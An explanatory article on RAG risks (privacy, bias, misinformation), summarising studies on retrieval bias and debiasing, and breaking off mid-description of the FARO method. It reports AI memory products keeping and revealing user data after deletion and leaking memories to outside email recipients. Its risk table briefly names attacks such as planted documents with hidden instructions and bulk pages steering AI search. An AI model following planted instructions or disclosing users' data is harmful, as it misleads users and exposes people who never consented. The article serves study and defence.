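# Ethical risks of retrieval-augmented generation: bias, privacy, misinformation and social effects

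## How does retrieval-augmented generation work, and where can it do harm?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. On its own, it can draw only on what it learned in training, called its parametric knowledge. RAG adds an external document store, which may be a company's files, a medical library or the web. RAG is used in AI search products such as Google AI Overviews, ChatGPT search and Perplexity, in assistants that answer from an organisation's files, and in agents that search during longer tasks.

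The name and basic design come from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Earlier systems had joined retrieval to language models mainly to pick a short answer out of a passage. Lewis and colleagues connected a searchable copy of Wikipedia to BART, a model that writes free text, and trained the two parts together.

### From document to answer

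The three stages of the process are indexing, retrieval and generation. These names come from *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. The system cleans the documents and cuts them into chunks, passages that it can index and retrieve separately. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Short chunks fit into a model's limited input and let a search find the exact text that answers a question. But cutting removes context that a reader needs to interpret a chunk, as *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) points out. A sentence that grants parental leave can end up in one chunk and the condition "after two years of service" in the next.

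Builders often let neighbouring chunks overlap to soften this problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that overlap brought no measurable benefit and made indexing more expensive. Giving the model more text did not reliably help either, because answer quality dropped once the retrieved text passed about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words).

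An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts of similar meaning have similar numbers. The system stores these lists in an index that it can search quickly. When a question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding too, and the retriever picks the chunks closest to it. In the 2020 design, closeness is the inner product of the question's embedding q(x) and the chunk's embedding d(z), and the probability of choosing chunk z for question x grows with the exponential of that score:

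p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

The retriever keeps only the k highest-scoring chunks, the "top k". Lewis and colleagues trained their system with k set to 5 or 10.

Many later systems add a reranker, which reorders the retrieved passages before they are passed to the model. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes rerankers that process the question and a passage together, which takes far more computation than the retriever's comparison of two separately computed embeddings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagen, Mothe and colleagues), the record of a September 2025 seminar, cites an estimate that one language-model reranker is five orders of magnitude less efficient than keyword search. A reranker is therefore usually given only a shortlist, and it cannot recover a document that the retriever left out.

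Finally the generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives the question and the chosen chunks. In one of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built, the probability of an answer y is a weighted sum over the top k chunks:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

A chunk outside the top k adds nothing to this sum, however true or important it is. The simpler design now in common use puts all k chunks in the model's input at once, and it also leaves out every other chunk. The interface may then add citations that link the answer to its sources.

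Suppose an employee asks a company assistant, "How much paid parental leave do I get?", and the assistant has room for two chunks. The scores below are invented.

| Chunk | Retriever score | Reranker score |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook, 2022: "Paid parental leave: employees get 12 weeks of paid parental leave." | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Personnel note: "Dana's paid parental leave extended by four weeks after complications at the birth." | 0.84 | 0.35 |
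| Policy update, 2026: "New mothers and fathers receive full salary for 16 weeks. This replaces the earlier rule." | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Without a reranker, the handbook and the note about Dana take the two places, so a colleague's medical history enters the model's input. The assistant answers "12 weeks" and cites the handbook. The citation is accurate because the handbook does state 12 weeks, but the answer is wrong. Researchers use the term "claim support" for the narrower test of whether the cited page states what the answer says. If a reranker receives all three chunks, it keeps the update and the handbook and drops Dana's note, and the generator has to choose between 16 weeks and 12.

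### Why organisations use retrieval

The first attraction of retrieval is that it can keep a model's answers current. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then put questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" to the same model with a Wikipedia index from each date. With the matching index, the model answered correctly for 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Swapping the index updated the answers without retraining. But the model also gave outdated answers when the index was out of date, so a company that leaves its 2022 handbook in the index should expect the same.

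Retrieval also reduces fabrication. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair written by BART alone and the other by the RAG system. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%. BART had 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, so this 2020 result doesn't show how large the gap would be with current models. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, still treats RAG as a way to reduce false statements about people, provided that the store contains the relevant information.

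Retrieval has two further benefits that matter especially for accountability. A system can show its sources, so a reader can open the handbook and check. An organisation can also use ordinary database tools to correct or delete a document, or to restrict who may retrieve it. According to the DSK, nobody can set access rights for particular facts in the language model itself, and deleting them remains largely unsolved. The DSK also cautions that a list of sources shows what the model was given but not how it arrived at its wording, and that retrieval does not remove any personal data the model absorbed in training.

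These benefits require extra storage and computing, and *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) gives this as a reason to train some retrieved knowledge back into a model's parameters. That knowledge would presumably then be harder to correct than it is in a store.

### Three settings

The same pipeline carries different risks depending on what it searches and who can write there.

An assistant over private files usually works from a fixed collection. Its operators know the sources in advance, few people can add to them, and one question typically triggers one retrieval step, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). The main worry is that personnel notes, patient records and contracts become searchable by meaning, so an employee can come across Dana's note without knowing that it exists. The DSK recommends separate roles and access rights for different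 groups of staff, but these address the problem only if someone has set them correctly on every document.

AI search products draw on the open web, where anyone can publish. The DSK requires an organisation to check that external data are lawful to use, suitable and accurate, and notes that web search regularly fails this standard. Because search engines have so many users, even a rare kind of error reaches many people. Hagen and colleagues describe a shift from a ranked list of links to a generated text with references, which saves searchers the work of extracting an answer but also removes the occasion to compare sources. Before the seminar, participants were split on whether RAG would replace ranked search for ordinary users, with 16 answering no and 13 yes.

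Agents can also start new searches themselves and act on what they find, so a mistake in the first search affects the next. Many agents keep memories of their users, so the document store also contains information about the user. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists seven products with long-term memory, which is on by default in all but Mistral's. The researchers created fictional users and ran about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. On average, the memory that a user could inspect showed about 20% fewer personal attributes than the product had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five products still revealed some of the deleted information.

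An agent's stored memories can cause harm even when nobody attacks the system. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tests agents for leaks of personal details from one area of a user's life into another, for sycophancy (telling users what they appear to want to hear) and for drift in how they use tools. For example, an agent that remembers a question about parental leave could mention a pregnancy in an email it drafts to the user's manager. In a proof of concept with Gemini, Jarin and colleagues found that memories leaked to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

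### Where harm enters

The parental-leave question can go wrong at every stage, by accident or because someone wants it to.

| Stage | Accident | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Nobody removed the 2022 handbook, and Dana's note sits in a folder open to all staff | Someone adds a false leave policy to the company wiki |
| Retriever | The old rule outscores the new one because its wording is closer to the question | The author of the false policy copies the phrasing of common leave questions |
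| Generator | The model gives a familiar figure from training and ignores the update | A document carries hidden instructions, and the model follows them |
| Interface | A fluent sentence and one link hide the conflict between two documents | A curious colleague asks question after question to draw out Dana's details |
| Wider web | Generated articles repeat the old rule, and search products retrieve them | A firm publishes pages in bulk to steer what AI search products answer |

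Problems in the document store are the easiest to foresee. Lewis and colleagues themselves warned that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

The retriever is a less obvious source of harm, because people tend to think of search as neutral. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents that differed in one feature, with 250 questions for each test. Retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, repeated the name in the question, spelled it exactly the same way or put the relevant sentence first. The researchers then paired a document that combined such features but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer. The retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time, and a language model given the documents they preferred performed 34%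 worse than with no documents. The researchers designed these pairs to provoke failure, so the rates do not describe an ordinary company search, but the same preferences put the handbook's short, repetitive line ahead of the update.

A second tendency is to favour text containing the answer that the retriever's underlying model has learned to expect. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared sentences that were identical except for the answer they contained. In all eight retrievers tested, the sentence with the familiar answer had a larger advantage when the underlying model found that answer more probable, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The correlation was weaker (0.13 to 0.30) but still present when the sentence with the familiar answer did not address the question. The experiment used template sentences and one-token answers,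 and it included only cases where the model already favoured the familiar answer, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how often real searches fail. If 12 weeks had long been the usual figure in a country, this tendency might also give the old handbook a slight advantage.

A generator may not use the right document even when it is in the input. The DSK warns that a model can fall back on its training when that conflicts with the document, and suggests instructing it to answer only from the supplied sources. Knowledge from training can also be useful. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. But because models draw on this knowledge, some statements in an answer with citations may not have come from the cited documents.

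How much of this the reader can notice depends on the interface. Hagen and colleagues observe that a list of search results shows the reader the documents, whereas generated text tends to minimise or mask uncertainty. An assistant that wrote "the 2022 handbook gives 12 weeks, a 2026 update gives 16" would help the employee much more than one that gave only one of the figures.

Accidents and attacks call for different precautions. Routine maintenance can remove the old handbook, but stopping a planted policy means controlling who can write to the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that changing the external content can be enough for an attack, without touching the model or the user's question. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, sort attacks by whether they target accuracy, privacy or fairness. Accidents and attacks are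 harder to separate in privacy, since a snooping colleague would exploit the same careless folder permission that exposes Dana's note by accident.

Retrieval-augmented generation can harm both the people who use it and people who don't. The employee who plans for 12 weeks gives up four weeks of paid leave. Dana never used the assistant, has no reason to suspect a disclosure, and gains nothing when someone corrects the leave figure. Publishers lose visits when an AI search product answers from their pages, and Hagen and colleagues argue that this leaves them little economic incentive to let such products index their work. The public depends on publishers continuing that work. Another risk raised at the same seminar is that people who routinely hand over the comparing and combining of sources will get worse at it.

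Harms at different stages can also compound, and *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the resulting errors are hard to trace. "12 weeks" could come from the old handbook, from a low score for the update or from the model's training, and the answer would look the same in each case. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs a record of which chunks the retriever returned, their scores and what the generator received.

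## Does adding retrieval make a model's answers more biased?

Adding retrieval can make a language model's answers more or less biased, even though it does not undo the model's training to avoid prejudiced answers. In some experiments retrieval raised bias even after researchers had removed every unfair document, while in others it lowered bias. The results depend on the model, the documents and what each test counts as bias.

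### How researchers measure bias

Output bias is a systematic tilt of answers towards one group or viewpoint, so measuring it takes many questions. Suppose a model predicts whether each student scored high or low on a reading test. Statistical parity compares how often it predicts "high" for girls and for boys:

gap = | P(predicted high | girl) − P(predicted high | boy) |

If the model predicts "high" for 60 of 100 girls and 45 of 100 boys, the gap is 0.15. This measure doesn't depend on who really scored high, so even a perfectly accurate model would show a gap if more girls than boys did. Equal opportunity is calculated only for the students who did score high. If the model correctly identifies 45 of 50 such girls and 32 of 40 such boys, its success rates are 90% and 80%, a gap of 0.10.

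The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests models for social bias. Each question describes a scene with two people and offers three answers: one person, the other person, or "not known". In one scene, a parent is deciding whether to lend a car to their kid or their elderly mother, and the question is "Who was reckless?" This version is ambiguous because the scene doesn't show who was reckless, so the right answer is "not known". Unambiguous versions add a fact that answers the question. According to *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts the benchmark to Spanish and Catalan, ambiguous questions measure how strongly answers reflect social biases, while unambiguous ones test whether a bias can override an answer given in the text.

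Let B be the number of answers that match the stereotype and O the number of other definite answers. The scores are:

unambiguous score = 2B / (B + O) − 1

ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × (2B / (B + O) − 1)

For example, a model given 100 ambiguous questions might answer "not known" 70 times, name the stereotyped person 20 times and name the other person 10 times. Its accuracy is 0.7, and 2 × 20/30 − 1 is 0.33, so its score is (1 − 0.7) × 0.33 = 0.10. With retrieval, the same model might answer "not known" only 50 times, name the stereotyped person 32 times and name the other person 18 times. Its score rises to 0.14 because it guesses more often, even though the stereotyped share of its definite answers falls slightly, from 67% to 64%.

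### Unfair, partly cleaned and clean documents

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, left the models unchanged and varied the documents. They considered three kinds of operator: one who uses a document store as it is, one who removes only well-known prejudices such as those about race and gender, and one who removes every prejudice. For each of three tasks, they put 80% of the data in the store and tested on the rest. They built six versions of the store, with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% unfair documents. The system retrieved five documents per question.

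The researchers created the unfair documents themselves. The first task asked the model to predict US students' reading scores using records from PISA, an international school test. In the unfair records, every girl scored high and every boy scored low. The second task used BBQ. Its fair documents were unambiguous scenes followed by the correct answer, and its unfair ones were ambiguous scenes followed by the stereotyped answer. The third task used HolisticBias, a collection of opening lines such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother." A small language model extended these lines into dialogues, and an automatic rater scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. The small model produced too few toxic dialogues, so the researchers told it to play a teacher inventing examples of biased speech.

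The table gives the results for four of the models, with BBQ scores multiplied by 100. Higher numbers mean more bias or toxicity.

| Measure and model | No retrieval | 0% unfair | 20% unfair | 100% unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA parity gap, Qwen3 8B | 0.059 | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.452 |
| PISA parity gap, Qwen3 14B | 0.012 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.345 |
| PISA parity gap, Nemo | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.290 |
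| PISA parity gap, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| BBQ score, Qwen3 8B | 2.6 | 12.3 | 16.2 | 16.3 |
| BBQ score, Qwen3 14B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| BBQ score, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Toxicity, Nemo | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3 8B | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.178 |

Unfair records carry over into predictions about students. The gap for Qwen3 8B grew with each increase in the share of unfair records, and had tripled by 20%. The gap for Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed, probably because the model gave nearly every student the same prediction. The BBQ scores follow a less consistent pattern, and Llama 3.2 3B had its worst score with the clean store.

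The rise with clean PISA records is harder to interpret, because the "fair" store held the original data and girls tend to outscore boys in reading. A model that learned this difference from the records would show a wider parity gap even if the store contained no prejudice. This objection applies less to equal opportunity, where the gap for Qwen3 14B also grew, from 0.025 to 0.131.

The researchers also tested two Llama 2 models and two GPT-4o models. The Llama 2 models looked fairer than the GPT models on PISA and BBQ, but worse on toxicity. Part of their advantage on BBQ comes from refusals, which Hu and colleagues count as unbiased answers. In the worked example above, suppose ten of the 70 "not known" answers had been refusals. The model would still have named the stereotyped person 20 times, but its score would have dropped from 0.10 to zero. Llama 2 7B refused about 10% of questions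 even without retrieval. The first version of *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) also reported that the Llama 2 models answered fewer than half of the BBQ questions correctly, and suggested that some of their apparent fairness was guesswork.

Removing only the well-known prejudices did not fully protect against bias. The researchers combined fair documents about one group with unfair documents about another. GPT-4o's answers about race became more biased when the store held unfair documents about nationality or sexual orientation. GPT-4o mini showed no consistent pattern, and its answers became less biased in some categories, such as physical appearance. Qwen3 8B's religion score jumps between −44 and +33 in steps of about 11 points, which suggests that it is based on very few definite answers. The pairings are therefore weak evidence about which prejudices spread to which others.

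### Why clean documents can raise bias

Hu and colleagues compared the GPT models' answers to the same 1,046 BBQ questions without retrieval and with retrieval from the fully cleaned store.

| Biased answers out of 1,046 | No retrieval | Uncleaned store | Clean store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 220 | 360 | 330 |
| GPT-4o mini | 224 | 340 | 354 |

Cleaning the store removed less than a quarter of the increase in bias for GPT-4o and none of it for GPT-4o mini. So on this task, most of the added bias cannot have come from prejudiced content in the store.

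Hu and colleagues propose that retrieved text makes a model more confident. Without documents, it often answers an ambiguous question with "not known". With five relevant-looking documents, it more often picks a person, and stereotypes it learned in training can influence the choice. In one example, the model had to identify the scammer from a news report about a banking scam that featured interviews with a Jewish man and a Catholic man. It first answered "not known". After receiving clean documents, including one in which a Jewish man was the victim of a scam, it named the Jewish man, even though its instructions were to choose "not known" if it did not know.

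The experiment cannot rule out a narrower explanation. The clean documents all came from unambiguous scenes, so each ended with a question and an answer that named a person, such as "The answer is the grandmother." A model given five of these documents may copy the pattern and name a person too. Handbooks and medical guidelines do not follow this format. Including some clean documents with "not known" answers would have helped to separate the two explanations.

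*Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some independent support for the broader explanation. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B a topic and the names of two Wikipedia articles, one from a female group and one from a male group, and asked which was relevant. The system retrieved ordinary Wikipedia text, not solved puzzles. When neither article was relevant, the model correctly answered "neither" 52% of the time without retrieval, but only 22% of the time with simple retrieval. Its preference for the articles about women grew from 0.06 to 0.17 on a measure where zero means equal treatment. In a parallel test with European and non-European articles, correct "neither" answers fell from 55% to 24%, and the model slightly favoured Europeans. Retrieval therefore made the model more likely to choose an irrelevant article, and the direction of the resulting bias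 varied.

When both articles were relevant, the gender gaps stayed within about 0.02 for all six methods tested. Retrieval reduced the geographic gap from 0.12 in favour of non-Europeans to 0.03 in favour of Europeans. The risk of bias seems greatest when the documents do not contain an answer. For example, a hiring assistant might be asked "Which of these two candidates is less reliable?" when neither CV gives any evidence of reliability.

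### Which component matters most

Wu and colleagues also changed one component at a time, using the questions in which both articles were relevant, and found that the retriever influenced fairness and accuracy most. Keyword search tilted results towards women. The large version of the embedding model E5 tilted them towards men because it ranked the relevant articles about women lower, and the smaller version came closest to balance. Steps that compress the retrieved text or decide whether to search at all had little effect. Increasing the generator's size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters left accuracy about the same but shifted answers towards men.

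In their clearest experiment, the researchers gave the model the same two correct articles and changed only the order. The gap was 0.13 in favour of men when the man's article came first, and 0.01 when the woman's did. If position were the only influence, the second order should have favoured women by a similar amount, so the model probably already leaned towards men, and the order either added to that bias or cancelled it. A reranker could in principle order documents to offset the bias, but it would need information about which group each document concerns and how far the generator leans.

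In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that the generator's size matters most and the retriever hardly matters. They asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements, such as "Blacks never tell the truth". The system retrieved three passages from Wikipedia or live web search. The table shows how often each model agreed when the passages came from the web.

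| Model | No retrieval | Keyword search | Embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Retrieval made the three models of 8 billion parameters or fewer agree with stereotypes more often, and the others less often. One example suggests how this can happen in a small model. The model was given a statement that assumed a woman called Betty was black and linked this to her love of soul food. The retriever found a historical text about soul food and the cooking of enslaved people. The text was not prejudiced, but the model treated it as confirmation and agreed with the statement.

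The dividing line at 8 billion parameters is less firm than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues give no sizes for the GPT and GLM models, so the comparison by size rests on three small models and one large one. Qwen3 14B is above the line, but it became less fair with retrieval in tests by Hu and colleagues. The claim that the retriever hardly matters also fits poorly with the table, where Llama 3 8B agreed with 15% of statements after keyword search and 25% after embedding search. With Wikipedia as the source, the same change raised Llama 3.2 1B's agreement from 17% to 43%. These results fit the findings of Wu and colleagues better than the conclusion Zhang and colleagues drew from them.

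Two of the studies tested GPT-4o mini and got opposite results. Retrieval raised its share of biased answers on BBQ but lowered its agreement with stereotypes in the other test. The two tests reward different behaviour. A fair model declines to choose an answer when a BBQ question is ambiguous, but retrieved documents encourage it to choose one. In the other test, a fair model firmly rejects stereotyped statements, and a capable model may find grounds for doing so in a web page that discusses the stereotype critically. The studies also used different documents, as Hu and colleagues built theirs from the benchmark itself and Zhang and colleagues used real web pages.

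The choice of measure may also explain why studies disagree about the effect of retrieving more documents. Wu and colleagues found that going from one document to five brought most methods close to gender balance, presumably because articles about men and women offset each other. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, Llama 3 8B agreed with more stereotypes as the number of documents rose from three to ten. Extra documents can balance the attention given to two groups while also giving a weak model more text to misread as support for a stereotype.

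### Two fixes for smaller models

Zhang and colleagues proposed two remedies, FairFT and FairFilter. FairFT retrains the retriever and leaves the generator unchanged. For each retrieved document, it measures how probable the fair answer is when the generator sees that document. It turns these probabilities into a target distribution Q over the documents, then adjusts the retriever to bring its distribution P closer to Q by minimising KL(P ‖ Q), a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Documents that help the generator give fair answers therefore rank higher.

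FairFilter needs no training. It prompts the generator to check whether each retrieved document could introduce bias, and sets aside those that could. It then prompts the generator to check whether any of these are essential for answering the question, and puts those back.

With web pages and the embedding retriever, FairFilter cut two small models' agreement with stereotypes, from 57.1% to 4.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 25.0% to 4.2% for Llama 3 8B. The version of FairFT trained on feedback from the smallest model only reduced it to 24.2% and 22.0%. FairFilter also kept most of the benefit of retrieval on a separate set of factual questions. Llama 3 8B with keyword search answered 24.6% correctly before filtering and 24.7% after, compared with 16.1% without retrieval. In the soul food example, the filter removed every document, so part of its success comes from having the model answer sensitive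 questions from what it learned in training.

Filtering works only if the model can recognise a harmful document and would have answered fairly without it. Mistral 7B met neither condition reliably, and filtering raised its agreement from 39.6% to 42.6%. Retrieval had improved GPT-4o mini's answers, but filtering raised its agreement from 22.6% to 25.6%, perhaps because it discarded some helpful pages. With FairFT, Mistral 7B's agreement fell by two points when it used web pages and rose by more than two points when it used Wikipedia.

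Neither fix addresses the problem that Hu and colleagues found with clean documents. Those documents contain no prejudiced text for a filter to remove, and neither method was tested on questions whose right answer is "not known". Hu and colleagues tried simpler measures on their toxic dialogues. With GPT-4o mini, average toxicity fell from 0.062 to 0.034 when they added an instruction to be respectful and avoid prejudice, to 0.044 when another model first summarised the retrieved text, and to 0.051 when a toxicity detector filtered the store. Keyword search and reranking had almost no effect. All these methods were tested on openly offensive text, which is easier to detect than a slight bias in otherwise reasonable documents. Later work such as *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also seeks remedies in the retrieval step.

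### Ordinary documents and newer models

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, criticise earlier studies for retrieving from documents of one or two sentences. They gave Llama 3 8B 250-word passages from Wikipedia and general web text, and measured bias on three sets of test sentences. One of their methods compares the probabilities the model assigns to a stereotyped word and its opposite in the same gap, such as "men" or "women" in a sentence about whom Julius rescued. On the main test set, retrieval lowered the average bias score from 2.72 to about 2.3. Bias fell in nine of ten categories and rose for socioeconomic status.

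Zhang and colleagues had found the same model much more willing to agree with stereotypes after retrieval, and some of the sentences in the two studies come from the same collection. The results probably differ because a long passage on a loosely related subject dilutes the model's word associations, whereas a direct question encourages the model to treat the passage as evidence. The direct-question test is closer to how someone would use a RAG system to ask about people. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) used public document collections that their creators had already labelled for bias, which avoided the need to write unfair text for the study.

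When Parihar and Cheng then asked the model to reason step by step before answering, retrieval no longer lowered the bias score. The score rose from 2.77 without retrieval to 3.41 or 3.53 with it, depending on the source. They argue that retrieval still reduces bias despite the higher scores, because the correlation between bias and some features of the text weakens. They ran each test only once, though they report similar results for a second small model, Mistral 7B. Both models are old by current standards, so the result doesn't establish how current reasoning models behave. It is a reason to test them, since many current systems reason before they answer.

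Few of these tests cover recent models, and the newest are the Qwen3 models from 2025, tested by Hu and colleagues. Larger models have tended to give fairer results, and that trend might continue, but the results for Qwen3 14B are mixed. With clean documents, its BBQ score barely changed, while its parity gap on student records grew tenfold. An organisation that wants to use retrieval for decisions about people would have to run its own comparison, using its own documents and including questions that the documents cannot answer.

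## How does bias pass from documents to answers, and can it be corrected?

A RAG system's answers become more one-sided as its documents do, and in several experiments the relationship is close to linear. An operator can therefore reduce bias by changing the documents, without retraining the generator. But the correction usually requires documents that lean the opposite way from the model, and the operator first has to decide what counts as a fair set of answers.

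### One document per question

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how much of a retriever's bias reaches the answer. They used 145 questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" Another 200 questions covered political controversies and offered a liberal and a conservative answer. The bias score is the same for documents and answers:

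bias = (texts favouring group 1 − texts favouring group 2) / all texts

Group 1 is women in the first test and conservatives in the second, so a system that names 30 women and 70 men scores −0.40.

The researchers took an embedding model with 109 million parameters and trained it, to varying degrees, to prefer documents about women or with conservative views. They trained 120 versions and attached 20 of them per test to six language models, which made 240 systems. Each system retrieved one document per question. In all six models, output bias rose roughly in line with retriever bias:

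R = s · E + L + ε

R is the output bias, E is the average bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the model's bias without documents. The slope s is the model's sensitivity to document bias. If s is 0.5, shifting E by 0.20 shifts R by 0.10. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as irrelevant or badly written documents.

If ε is small, output bias reaches zero when E is −L/s. A model biased towards men therefore needs a retriever biased towards women, and the lower the model's sensitivity, the stronger the retriever's bias must be. The table shows each model's bias without documents and the retriever bias that cancelled it.

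| Model | Gender, model alone | Gender, cancelling retriever | Politics, model alone | Politics, cancelling retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | 0.38 | −0.85 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | 0.34 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | 0.32 | −0.81 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.53 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | 0.38 | −0.81 | 0.53 |

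The original retriever leaned towards men and liberals. In eleven of the twelve cases, the retriever that cancelled the system's bias leaned towards women or conservatives, so a neutral retriever would have left most of these systems biased.

The political-bias results also show that ε can be large. Llama 405B's answers scored −0.47 with the original retriever, whose bias was −0.43, and zero with a retriever whose bias was 0.04. Based on a line through these two points, the answers would score about −0.04 with neutral documents, whereas the model scored −0.81 without documents. For Llama 8B, the same rough estimate is −0.24, compared with −0.85 without documents. A relevant document seems to displace much of the model's own bias, so an operator cannot calculate the right tilt for the retriever by testing the model without documents.

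The retraining did little damage to search quality. On general retrieval tests, the cancelling retrievers scored between 0.481 and 0.528, against 0.526 for the original. Another method, which needed less computation, shifted each question's embedding towards the word "female" or "republican", but it lowered the score to between 0.369 and 0.506. Picking at random among the top eight documents had no noticeable effect on bias, because most of them leaned the same way. One further model, Qwen 2 7B, leaned so strongly and responded so little to documents that no retriever balanced its political answers.

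### Several documents

Training a new retriever for every level of bias is laborious. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues obtained the same control with a reranker. They split a store of political statements into two groups, liberal and conservative, retrieved the best match from each, and chose between the two matches at random. If the probability of choosing the match from group 1 is m, the average document bias is 2m − 1. The relationship between document bias and answer bias was again roughly linear in all four models they tested.

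The same group extended the method to several documents in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their approximation is

R ≈ b + w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ

Here k is the number of documents, and Eₚ is the average bias, over all questions, of the documents at position p. The weight wₚ is the influence of that position on the answer. The intercept b is the output bias that remains when the documents at every position are balanced. It combines the model's own bias with any other constant effect.

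Take an invented system with three documents, an intercept of 0.20, and weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Balanced documents leave an output bias of 0.20. A tilt of −1/3 at every position brings it to zero:

0.20 + (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) × (−1/3) = 0

A tilt of −1/3 means that one document in three comes from group 1 and two in three come from group 2. The operator could instead change only the first position, but then five in six of the documents placed there would need to come from group 2. Changing only the third position would not be enough, because drawing all of its documents from group 2 would still leave a bias of 0.10. If the intercept were 0.70, even filling every position from group 2 would leave a bias of 0.10.

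To estimate real weights, Zhao and colleagues ran four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 political and 220 gender questions. They tried 36 combinations of tilts for two documents, 64 for three and 243 for five, and fitted the formula to the results. Llama gave the first documents the most weight in both tests. Qwen weighted documents fairly evenly on political questions but gave later ones more weight on gender questions. Each document position had less influence as the number of documents grew.

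The formula assumes that each document's effect is independent of the others. This cannot be quite right, since a second document may repeat or contradict the first. In some five-document gender tests, the fitted weight for a document position was negative, so placing a woman's biography there made the system choose women less often.

The researchers then tested the formula on combinations they had not used to fit it. By their count, it predicted output bias in 17 of 24 settings (four models, two kinds of bias, and two, three or five documents). For political bias, it explained 90% to 99% of the variation. Its worst result was 40%, for gender bias in Gemma with five documents. These tests used the same questions as the fitting, but the political weights also worked reasonably well on a second set of questions.

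The form of the question may matter more. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.52 on gender when Kim and colleagues asked it to name someone, but only −0.07 when Zhao and colleagues asked it to choose between a man and a woman. The questions also differed in other ways, but an intercept measured on multiple-choice questions may not hold for open ones.

### Trading relevance against bias

The group's method for choosing documents is called FARO. Its goal is the most relevant selection whose predicted output bias stays between −0.1 and 0.1. That limit applies to the whole set of questions, so the choice for one question affects what is allowed for the others. FARO avoids solving for all of them at once:

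1. It retrieves 20 candidates for each question, each with a relevance score and a label a, which is +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 2.
2. It sets a penalty μ and gives each candidate an adjusted score at each position, equal to relevance − (μ/N) · wₚ · a, where N is the number of questions.
3. For each question separately, it finds the assignment of documents to positions with the highest total score.
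4. It uses the linear formula to predict the output bias of the resulting selection across all questions.
5. It repeats this for 81 values of μ and, among the selections within the limit, picks the most relevant one.

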